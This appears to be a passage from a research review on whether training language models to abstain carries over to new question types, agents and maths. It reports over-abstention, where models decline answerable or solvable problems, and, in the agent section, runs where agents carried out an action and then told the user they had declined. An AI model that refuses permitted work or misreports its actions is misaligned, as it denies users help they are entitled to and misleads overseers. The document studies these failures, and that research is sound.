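| One label per question | 47.70 → 30.98 | 9.94 → 9.80 | 1.2 → 0.8 |
| Confidence in words | 58.91 → 51.11 | 10.68 → 13.62 | 1.5 → 1.1 |
| Ten samples per question (Multisample) | 67.72 → 64.73 | 15.89 → 24.37 | 1.5 → 1.1 |

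Under the Multisample method, prudence barely fell, but over-conservativeness rose from 15.89% to 24.37%. The model kept up its rate of catching errors partly by declining more questions overall, so prudence alone overstates how well the skill carried over. Its discrimination was lower than on TriviaQA, though still better than that of the untrained model.

How the training data expressed uncertainty also made a difference. With a single label per question, the trained model declined more of the new questions than the untrained one but was no better at choosing which to decline. Adding a phrase about confidence to each known answer, such as "I'm fairly confident that", preserved an advantage over the untrained model. Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence that training did not merely teach a shortcut specific to TriviaQA. This seems fair for the two better methods, though TriviaQA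 and Natural Questions are similar, both consisting of short English questions about public facts, with short answers.

Cheng and colleagues ran nearly the same test with a smaller Llama 2 model, training it on TriviaQA and testing it on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. Fine-tuning raised the truthful rate (correct answers plus abstentions on questions labelled unknown) from 61.47% with a prompt alone to 69.92%. But 75.35% of the questions were labelled unknown, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher than any of their trained models.

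Compared with prompting, fine-tuning raised correct abstentions from 41.72% to 53.99% of all questions and lowered correct answers from 19.75% to 15.93%. A more cautious threshold for answering could produce both changes without the model getting any better at telling which questions it can answer. Direct preference optimisation raised both correct abstentions (to 45.60%) and correct answers (to 20.91%), which a change of threshold cannot easily explain.

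### Reinforcement learning on newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, using either fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels, as in R-Tuning, or reinforcement learning with the three-way reward. They then tested the models without documents on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two or more facts.

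The table compares each model before and after training. Each pair gives the fall in wrong answers, then the fall in right answers, both in percentage points of all questions.

| Test set | Model | "I don't know" fine-tuning: wrong / right | Three-way reward: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama | 6.7 / 18.0 | 18.3 / 0.1 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 47.5 / 16.0 | 35.1 / 4.2 |
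| HotpotQA | Llama | 27.2 / 10.8 | 35.0 / 0.8 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 52.3 / 12.9 | 48.0 / 2.1 |
| MuSiQue | Llama | 39.5 / 6.0 | 48.7 / 2.3 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen | 74.6 / 6.5 | 71.4 / 4.3 |

This is the best evidence that abstention can carry over between sets of factual questions. After reinforcement learning, both models avoided many errors on all three new collections and gave up few right answers. This trade is worthwhile in every row even if an error counts against a model only an eighth as much as a right answer counts for it. Fine-tuning did worse, and on Natural Questions the Llama model lost almost three right answers for each error it avoided.

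The small losses may slightly understate how often the three-way reward makes a model decline questions it could answer, because training can also improve the model's answers. On Natural Questions, Llama got 47.4% right after reinforcement learning with a two-way reward, compared with 43.8% with the three-way reward. Some of that gap probably comes from questions that the model trained with the three-way reward declined but could have answered.

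A stricter standard than the model's own past performance is the score of a model that declines every question, which is zero. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the models trained with the three-way reward beat zero in three of the six rows (Llama on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and Qwen on HotpotQA). The fine-tuned models beat it in one. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, Qwen declined 91% of the questions after reinforcement learning and was still wrong more often than right on the rest, so at that penalty it would have scored higher by declining them all.

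The two methods differed more when Wei and colleagues trained and tested the models with retrieved documents. The fine-tuned Llama model declined 18.5% of the questions in CRAG but only 2.9% of those in Natural Questions, down from 4.4% before training. After reinforcement learning, it declined 24.0% in CRAG and 21.4% in Natural Questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that their method teaches a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge instead of patterns in one dataset. The results are consistent with that conclusion for factual questions, but they come from only two models, which are similar in size and much weaker than the strongest models now in use.

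### Questions the model cannot know

The highest refusal rates in this literature come from questions that no model should answer. Zhang and colleagues used three sets of these questions. FalseQA contains questions with false premises, such as "Why can mice catch cats?" NEC covers invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. The third set is the unanswerable part of SelfAware. R-Tuning models declined 87% to 99% of these questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1% to 35%, even with a prompt that allowed them to refuse.

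These figures are weaker evidence for a general skill than they appear, because Zhang and colleagues did not also test answerable questions as a control. They used only the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware, although the dataset also includes 2,337 answerable ones.

The paper's other results show why the omission matters. The smallest replacement model had the weakest discrimination on ParaRel's new subjects, yet a replacement model of that size declined between 98% and 99.9% of the unanswerable questions, more than the 7-billion-parameter model did on all three sets. After training on MMLU, a model of the smallest size also declined 97.6% of the MMLU questions from new subjects, all of which have answers. A model can evidently refuse unanswerable questions at a high rate without distinguishing them from answerable ones.

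Cheng and colleagues tested their models on 8,857 questions from ALCUNA, which describes artificial entities made by altering the attributes of real ones. Before fine-tuning, the model declined 91.67% of the questions when a prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. After fine-tuning on trivia, it declined 98.01%, so the training accounts for at most about six percentage points. Here too, every question was unanswerable.

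Yang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by building two sets of 1,000 questions each. PUQA contains questions about who wrote scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have learned about. PKQA contains easy questions that the model wrote itself and had already answered correctly. After Multisample training, the model declined 86.2% of PUQA questions and 9.4% of PKQA questions, compared with 28.9% and 1.5% with a prompt alone. The model had therefore not begun to decline everything.

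The model might also have become more likely to decline any question about who wrote a paper. PKQA doesn't rule this out, because its questions cover films, food, sport and other everyday topics, while every PUQA question has the same wording apart from the title. A closer control would use the same wording with famous papers whose authors the model can name. The result also depended heavily on the training method. The version with one label per question declined only 34.2% of PUQA, not much more than the untrained model.

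### Changing the form or the task

Most of these tests change the topic of the questions but keep the format. When Yang and colleagues tested their TriviaQA-trained model on MMLU, the questions were still largely about knowledge, but each had four answer options. With the Multisample method, prudence fell to 9.53%, from 67.72% on TriviaQA. The model got about half the questions right and rarely declined the rest. Yang and colleagues point out that guessing among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time. That helps explain why the model kept answering, but if it had learned a general skill of admitting ignorance, it should have declined more often.

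Adding just 284 MMLU questions to the training set raised prudence to 78.95%. It also raised over-conservativeness to 44.61%, meaning that the model declined nearly half of the questions it used to get right, and cut accuracy from 49.90% to 33.73%. Even so, the model's approximate $d'$ rose from 0.4 to 0.9. This may be the fairest evidence on whether training on more kinds of task helps. Such training does seem to help with the kinds it includes. But if refusal were a task-agnostic skill, the model should not have needed the multiple-choice examples.

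Supplying candidate answers also weakened abstention in the newer models. Wei and colleagues separately scored comparison questions in CRAG that name the two possible answers. Their model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" declined only 5.8% of them, about half as many as before fine-tuning, and got 43.7% wrong. The version trained with the three-way reward declined 14.6% and got 16.5% wrong, so abstention training does not have to cause this weakness.

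*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks. Besides MMLU, its datasets included puzzles that link several facts, a test of common sense about how a situation continues, and the identification of propaganda techniques in long news articles. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels was one of the stronger of the 11 existing methods compared. Training on one dataset and testing on another lowered "abstain accuracy", the share of questions on which the model correctly chooses whether to answer or decline. Transfer from one language model to another also lowered it.

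These results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, but much of the gap could arise because abstain accuracy depends on the threshold for declining to answer, unlike average precision. For example, a model might decline 95% of the questions it would get wrong and half of those it would get right. On a dataset where it would get 30% of the questions right, it makes the right choice about 82% of the time. On an easier dataset, where it would get 80% right, that figure falls to 59%, which is worse than if it had answered everything, even though its discrimination is the same on both.

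Feng and colleagues saw an extreme case of a badly placed threshold. On the fact-linking puzzles, where the model failed most of the training questions, fine-tuning led it to decline every test question. They blame the imbalance in the training set. A developer could correct such a threshold with a few examples from the new task. If the model had lost the ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it cannot, that would be much harder to restore, and abstain accuracy does not show which problem a model has. Whether refusal is a general skill remains unsettled. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still lists poor transfer across domains as a weakness of this kind of training, but it relies on Feng and colleagues for the point and reports no new test.

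The evidence supports only a narrower form of the first of the three steps in the original argument. Training a model to abstain on some short factual questions helps it abstain appropriately on others, more reliably with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning on fixed labels, but the model usually becomes somewhat worse at telling questions it can answer from those it can't. The second step has not been properly tested. The third goes beyond the evidence, because just adding four answer options to the questions made abstention nearly disappear.

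## Questions that call for abstention for a different reason

Trivia training teaches a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Other questions call for abstention no matter how much the model knows, because they assume something untrue, leave out a necessary detail, or rest on documents that disagree. If trivia training teaches a general skill, it should help with these questions too.

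### The grounds for abstaining

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intent is unclear. The table gives examples of four of these and of three other reasons: a fact the model has not stored, conflicting documents, and an action an agent should not take.

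| Ground | Example | Would doubt about a stored fact reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact not stored | Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | Yes |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Only if the premise is also unfamiliar |
| Missing context | How much prednisone should my dog get at 5 mg per kg? | Perhaps, if the model's guesses at the weight vary |
| Ambiguous question | Who is the prime minister? | Perhaps, if the model does not always assume the same country |
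| Outdated fact | Who holds a record that someone broke after the model's training ended? | No, because the old answer is well stored |
| Conflicting documents | Which year's version is this file, if its metadata gives 2024 and the registry gives 2025? | No, because the answer depends on the documents |
| Unwise action | Should an agent transfer $500 when the tool for verifying the transfer is missing? | No, because no fact is in doubt |

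Trivia training links "I don't know" to questions that are unfamiliar to the model or that it answers differently on each attempt. This could help with some of the other grounds for abstention. Asked about the dog, a model might fill in a weight of 10 kg on one attempt and 25 kg on the next, and so recommend 50 mg and then 125 mg. Its answers would vary in much the same way for a birthplace it has not stored. But if the model has learned a fact that is now outdated, it will give the same old answer every time. To reject the Einstein question, the model has to recall that he won only one Nobel Prize and detect that the question contradicts this. We should therefore expect trivia training to carry over to grounds that make the model's answers unstable, and much less to the others.

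Most of the evidence on this is indirect, because it comes from models trained on other mixtures of questions or models not specially trained to abstain.

### Results by type of question

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They also measured precision to check for indiscriminate refusal, and found that most abstentions were on unanswerable questions.

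Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. The models had trouble with every type of question that called for abstention, except those with no known answer. On average, Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

On questions whose answers had changed since training, the models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less well. We would expect this if learning the old answer well makes a model less uncertain. On maths problems with missing information, the more accurate models tended to abstain better. These opposite trends are hard to explain if models rely on a single ability to recognize unanswerable questions.

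Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of its training. Fine-tuning on example responses and then on preferences made the model better at abstaining for most reasons, but worse at abstaining when the context lacked a key detail. They suggest that the training data contained too few examples of missing context. If so, training on other reasons to abstain did not make up for that shortage.

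### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained, usually with rewards for correct final answers, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on the maths and science questions where reasoning training improved accuracy. When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models often made one up. Their chains of thought expressed more doubt than their final answers did, so part of the problem was that doubts in the reasoning were left out of the answer.

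Newer models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench and half were school maths problems, some with a number removed. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the opposite was true of the ordinary versions. The reasoning versions detected that information was missing within about the first quarter of their chain of thought, but kept working on the problem.

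Tsvilodub and colleagues used this observation to design a reward. If a chain of thought has $n$ sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \text{correct} - 0.5 \cdot \frac{n-k}{n},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a right abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 but writes 40 sentences before abstaining earns about 0.63. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92. Training four small models this way raised their correct abstentions by 15 to 18 points (the paper gives both figures) and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. A simpler reward for being correct also improved abstention, at a cost of 2 points. However, the training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn these grounds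 from examples, but not that they can learn them from trivia.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar result in robotics. It tested whether models that plan a robot's actions from an image and an instruction abstain when they should. Within the GPT 5.4 family, model size had little effect, and more reasoning effort led to less abstention.

### The strongest current models

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". One version included the right answer among the choices, and the other replaced it with a wrong one.

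Removing the right answer made little difference to how often any of the models abstained, raising abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The models' abstention rates differed widely, however. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time when the right answer was available and 74.1% when it was not. The figures were 36.1% and 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 6.4% and 10.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If we count abstentions without a right answer as hits and those with one as false alarms, $d'$ is about 0.3 for all three. This means they were about equally poor at detecting that no option was right, even though their thresholds for abstaining were very different.

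Astra's results suggest that a model can be good at abstaining when it does not know a fact but poor at abstaining when all the available choices are wrong. When the right answer was available, Astra attempted 37% of the questions, and the published scores imply that it got about nine in ten of those right, so it seems to have judged well which findings it knew. But when the right answer was missing, it still chose a wrong one 26% of the time.

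There are two reasons for caution. Other models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientists reviewed them, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible. Wilcox and colleagues also count every abstention as a mistake when the correct answer is available, although a model that does not know the answer may be right to abstain.

### From dated questions about a text to other tasks

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about what was true at a particular time. One example is who the actress Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. She had no spouse in those years, so the right response was to abstain, but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre. Each training question came with a long text, and the model had to abstain if the text did not establish the answer. The model was therefore learning to check a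 document rather than its memory, so the study tests transfer from a different skill than answering trivia.

The researchers tested the models on MMLU, HellaSwag and SQuAD. In HellaSwag, the model picks the continuation of a situation that makes sense, and in SQuAD it answers questions about a supplied passage. The researchers removed the right option from 12% of the questions in MMLU and HellaSwag. About half of the 3,000 SQuAD questions had no answer in the passage. We calculated the rates below from the paper's counts of right and wrong abstentions for each model before and after fine-tuning on the easier half of TimeQA.

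| Test set | Model size | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.5B | 15% → 18% | 15% → 9% | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 7B | 3% → 14% | 3% → 8% | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| MMLU | 1.5B | 8% → 12% | 6% → 8% | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| MMLU | 7B | 7% → 17% | 3% → 5% | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| SQuAD | 1.5B | 83% → 69% | 71% → 45% | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| SQuAD | 7B | 13% → 69% | 1% → 22% | 1.1 → 1.3 |

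Fine-tuning improved discrimination in all six cases, so some of the skill carried over. But the gains were small, and on HellaSwag and MMLU the models still answered more than four-fifths of the questions that had no right option. The large change for the 7-billion-parameter model on SQuAD came mostly from a more cautious threshold. SQuAD is also the test most like the training, because both supply a text. Fine-tuning on the harder half of TimeQA produced smaller gains or none.

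Reinforcement learning on TimeQA nearly eliminated abstention on other datasets. After training on the easier half of TimeQA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model declined to answer only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, 8 of 240 in MMLU and 5 of 240 in HellaSwag. Zhou, Jin and colleagues describe this as overconfidence and conclude that abstention is hard to generalize to new domains.

The reward they chose probably explains much of this result. A perfect answer earned 2 points, a right abstention earned 1, and any mistake earned 0. Suppose a question has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and the model's answer has probability $p$ of being exactly right. Abstaining is worth $u$ and answering is worth at least $2p$, so the model should abstain only if

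$$u > 2p.$$

Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable. A model that could not identify them would do better to guess whenever it had more than about a 6% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues' three-way reward does penalize wrong answers, and their models kept abstaining on new datasets. The TimeQA result is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. The balance of the training data also mattered. When the researchers raised the share of unanswerable questions to half, the model declined every question in the test set.

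### Trivia training with documents supplied

Many systems search for documents and give them to the model with the user's question. The model then has to judge whether the documents help, as well as whether it knows the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied how R-Tuning affects this judgement. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with "I don't know" targets, then tested it with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents, and with one helpful document among nine irrelevant ones. They chose irrelevant documents that closely resembled relevant ones.

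In the table, "known" questions are those the original model could reliably answer from memory. The rates for unknown questions are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Documents supplied | Model | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% | 5% |
| None | R-Tuning | 10.5% | 28% |
| Ten irrelevant | Original | 35.5% | 37% |
| Ten irrelevant | R-Tuning | 67.8% | 76% |
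| One helpful, nine irrelevant | Original | 0% | 0% |
| One helpful, nine irrelevant | R-Tuning | 6.6% | 7% |

Without documents, R-Tuning raised over-abstention (declining questions the model could have answered) from 0 to 10.5%, but the model still declined unknown questions more often than known ones. With irrelevant documents, most of that difference disappeared, and the trained model declined about two-thirds of the questions it could have answered from memory and three-quarters of those it could not. The original model also over-abstained when given these documents, but R-Tuning nearly doubled the rate.

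This is not visible in the overall score, which counts right answers plus abstentions on unknown questions. With irrelevant documents, R-Tuning raised that score from 29.0% to 45.7%, but a model that declined every question would have scored 49%.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning teaches a model to abstain according to its internal state, but not to resist distracting text. They instead included irrelevant documents in the training examples, with the right answer as the target for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones. Given ten irrelevant documents, the model declined 27.0% of the known questions and 58% of the unknown ones, a much better separation. But it also learned to give documents too little attention. When one of the ten contained the answer, it still declined 29% of the questions it could not answer from memory. Versions trained with helpful documents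 in every example as well, and with the right answer always as the target, never abstained in any of the three tests.

### Abstain-R1's claim of transfer

The most favorable evidence comes from a model trained to abstain for several reasons. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,600 examples from parts of AbstentionBench, covering subjects from medicine to social bias. They then used reinforcement learning on answerable and unanswerable problems. On an unanswerable problem, the model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing or wrong. On an answerable one, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

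On their own test, which draws on the same parts of AbstentionBench, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. In 81% of those cases it also gave the right reason, which is better evidence of understanding than a bare "I don't know". Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, while the share the model declined rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%.

Liang and colleagues claim that this ability generalizes to two benchmarks that the model never saw in training. The results there are positive but much smaller:

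- **Abstain-QA**, a multiple-choice set: the model declined 40.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%, and 16.8% of the answerable ones, up from 15.3%. Accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (52.9% to 53.3%).
- **SelfAware**: it declined 91.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 82.3%. There was no answerable control, so a more cautious threshold could explain the whole gain.

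The Abstain-QA result suggests better discrimination, with $d'$ rising from about 0.5 to 0.7. But DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, had a $d'$ of about 1.5. It declined only 9.1% of the unanswerable questions, but almost none of the answerable ones (0.2%). Liang and colleagues argue that reliable abstention does not come from scale alone. That holds for how often a model abstains, but on this benchmark the larger model was better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

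The gain in accuracy on their own test is also less reassuring than it looks. When they ran the same training without unanswerable examples, the model got 67.5% of the answerable questions right and declined only 0.5% of them. Learning to abstain therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The new benchmarks also don't show that a model trained to abstain for one reason can learn to abstain for another, because the training data already covered missing information, false premises and questions with no known answer.

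### From withholding an answer to withholding an action

An agent's decision to abstain can depend on what it finds during a task. It may discover only after several steps that a tool is broken or that two records disagree, and by then it may have done something irreversible. Liu and colleagues group the reasons for an agent not to act into eight types: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, conflicting constraints, high stakes, inadequate tools, a tool that fails, conflicting evidence, and a risk that emerges partway through.

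How well agents did depended heavily on the reason for abstaining. Averaged over 17 models, they handled both the sound and the faulty version of a task in 67% of cases when the fault was the lack of a suitable tool, but in only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. They were no better at abstaining when the task would change something, such as sending an email, than when it only asked for a report. In 74% of the cases where the problem emerged during a task and the agent failed to abstain, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output.

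For an agent, abstaining also means not taking the action. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they carried out the action and then told the user that they had declined. A test that checks only the final message could count such a run as a success. Learning to write "I don't know" after a trivia question gives a model no practice at stopping before an action.

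## Declining on mathematics and reasoning

A model asked where Blaine Willenborg was born has either stored the fact or not, and working on the question for longer rarely helps. In mathematics, a model may have learned every rule a problem requires and still make a mistake in one of the steps, and it may be poor at predicting beforehand whether it will reach the answer. But it can often check an answer once it has one, by putting a solution back into the equation, trying a formula on a small case or running a program.

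A model therefore usually does better on a derivation if it works through the problem before deciding whether to abstain. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Suppose also that it solves half of all problems of a certain type. If it has to decide at the outset, it should decline them all, for a score of 0. If it works through each problem first, half of its answers pass a check, and 95% of those are right. The other half fail the check, and only 5% of those are right. Giving only the answers that pass scores $0.95 - 3 \times 0.05 = 0.80$ on half of the problems, or 0.40 on average. A model that had learned from trivia to say "I don't know" as soon as a question looked unfamiliar would decline such problems without trying them and score 0.

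### Direct tests

A direct test would train a model to abstain on factual questions only, run it on maths, logic or code, and count refusals separately from errors. The clearest example is Wei and colleagues' test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their model declined nearly all of the problems after fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels, but very few after reinforcement learning. How far abstention spreads from facts to arithmetic evidently varies widely. But GSM8K is only one set of easy problems, and similar tests on logic puzzles or code are hard to find.

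Other studies have some of what is needed to test whether refusal training on factual questions makes models decline maths problems. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) fine-tunes models on answers that match their existing knowledge, and its benchmarks include GSM8K and the programming problems of HumanEval+. But it tests refusal on factual questions, half of them answerable and half built on false premises or invented things. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) separates refusals from errors by searching each response for refusal phrases before grading it, but only on trivia and multiple-choice exam questions. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) covers maths, but it trains on arithmetic and GSM8K problems as well as TriviaQA, so any refusals on maths may not result from the trivia training.

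Accuracy on a maths benchmark can't fill this gap. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems before abstention training. The table gives four possible results afterwards.

| After training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| The model declines most of its failures | 80 | 5 | 15 | 80% |
| The model declines problems it could solve | 65 | 15 | 20 | 65% |
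| The model makes more mistakes | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show how the training affected maths. Unchanged accuracy could mean that the training had no effect or that it helped a great deal. Lower accuracy could mean that the model declines to answer too often, which a developer might fix by adjusting the threshold, or that it has lost skill, which is harder to repair. By accuracy alone, Wei and colleagues' fine-tuned model would seem to have lost the ability to add.

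The prompt and the grader can also hide refusals. If the prompt requires a number, a model may guess when it would otherwise have declined. A grader that checks only for the right number will mark "I don't know" as an error.

### An "Unknown" option on solvable logic problems

Models sometimes decline problems they could solve, even without special training to abstain on factual questions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, call this "abstention inflation". They tested three models on 1,000 logic problems, each of which gives some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true or false. Half came from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles that can need long chains of deduction, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. Every problem had a definite answer. The models first chose between "True" and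 "False", then answered the same problems with "Unknown" as a third choice.

| Model | FLD accuracy | FLD "Unknown" | FOLIO accuracy | FOLIO "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0% → 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2% → 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0% → 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, the extra option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Difficulty does not explain the difference, because GPT-5.4-nano answered only half the questions in one four-option set correctly but chose "Unknown" for only 5.6% of the set.

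How many of the declined problems could the models really solve? Ling and colleagues put these problems to the models again without the third option, and about 66% of the answers were right. Since a coin toss would get 50%, let $\alpha$ be the share that the models could solve, and assume that they guessed on the rest:

$$0.66 = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha), \qquad \alpha \approx 0.32.$$

So the models could work out about a third of the problems they abstained on, or 11% of all the problems. They were guessing on the other two-thirds, and when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, declining a 50-50 guess does not lower the expected score. Even the estimate of a third may be too high, because the follow-up message told the models that the problem could be reasoned out and that they should pay more attention. Some of the right answers may have come from a more careful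 second attempt.

"Unknown" also probably did not always mean "I don't know" here. When Ling and colleagues added the option, they changed the instruction to ask whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined. Under that instruction, "Unknown" is a claim that the premises do not settle whether the conclusion is true. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choice, the models gave this reason at least 94.6% of the time, rather than saying that the problem was too hard. Many of the "abstentions" may therefore have been wrong answers.

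The same change in wording also weakens the paper's argument that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option says. Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Triangular", and the models chose these nearly as often. But the instruction still mentioned undetermined conclusions, so a model could reasonably infer what "Triangular" stood for.

Having "Unknown" as an option probably lets models stop before they have done the work that would show a problem is solvable. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether "Kendra is presidential" followed from a list of nonsense facts. With only two choices, it combined five of the facts and correctly answered "True". With "Unknown" as a third choice, it noticed that no fact directly stated one of the links it needed, and answered "Unknown" without trying to derive that link. The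 models also chose "Unknown" more often as the proofs got longer, which fits this explanation.

The models chose "Unknown" too readily, but they could often tell when it was right. They answered "Unknown" on 85.1% of the problems whose premises left the conclusion open, against 34.5% of the solvable ones. That gives a $d'$ of about 1.4, which is better than most of the trained models achieved on unfamiliar factual questions.

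To find out where this readiness comes from, Ling and colleagues compared base models, which are only pre-trained, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, the fine-tuned version was more accurate but also chose "Unknown" more often on solvable problems. On FLD, abstention rose by roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two larger models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the accuracy gain remained but most of the extra abstention disappeared.

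An examination of Olmo-3-7B's internals gave a similar result. Adding the option raised the log-odds of "Unknown", relative to the other two answers, by 11.7 in the fine-tuned version and 5.4 in the base model, but by only 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen a tendency that pre-training created. Ling and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data make no distinction between questions that have no answer and questions that are too hard for the model, so the model learns that declining is acceptable whenever a problem is difficult.

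The experiment does not test this, though it is plausible. Instruction tuning mixes many kinds of examples, and the researchers did not vary how many involved abstaining or train any model to decline factual questions. The results therefore show that ordinary fine-tuning can make a small model too ready to call a solvable problem undetermined, but not that training it to say "I don't know" on factual questions does so. The three models in the table also ran on a partner company's servers, and Ling and colleagues warn that they performed very differently from the public versions.

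### From unanswerable maths to factual questions

Some researchers have studied transfer in the other direction, from maths to facts. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) first measured how ordinary reinforcement learning on contest maths affects abstention. Their models abstained less often after training (the "tax" of the title), as did the reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

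The researchers then built a dataset, SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), by having another model, o3-mini, remove essential information from solvable problems or make it vague. In a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, for example, o3-mini replaced the range with "some positive integers". The researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones and told the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The model earned 1 point for solving a solvable problem or declining an altered one, and 0 otherwise.

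The table compares reinforcement learning without and with these problems. SelfAware contains factual questions, UMWP contains unanswerable word problems, and the other two sets contain solvable maths problems.

| Model | SelfAware declined | UMWP declined | MATH-500 solved | AMC23 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 94% | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% → 99% | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
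| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% → 70% | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% → 35% | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

Shi and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues before them, used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. The rise on SelfAware therefore cannot support Shi and colleagues' view that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge rather than just a surface pattern. The model that declined 99% of the questions may have started to decline every factual question. And because nobody could answer these questions, the results are weak evidence about whether a model trained on maths would decline trivia that it doesn't know.

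Scores on MATH-500, which serves as a rough control, stayed the same in three of the four models, so these models had not begun to decline solvable problems at random. The losses on AMC23 are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost the most, 10 points, but over-abstention is an unlikely cause because the model hardly ever declined even the unanswerable problems. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so although the researchers averaged eight runs, a 10-point loss amounts to four problems. They did not count refusals on solvable problems separately from errors, so the cause is unclear.

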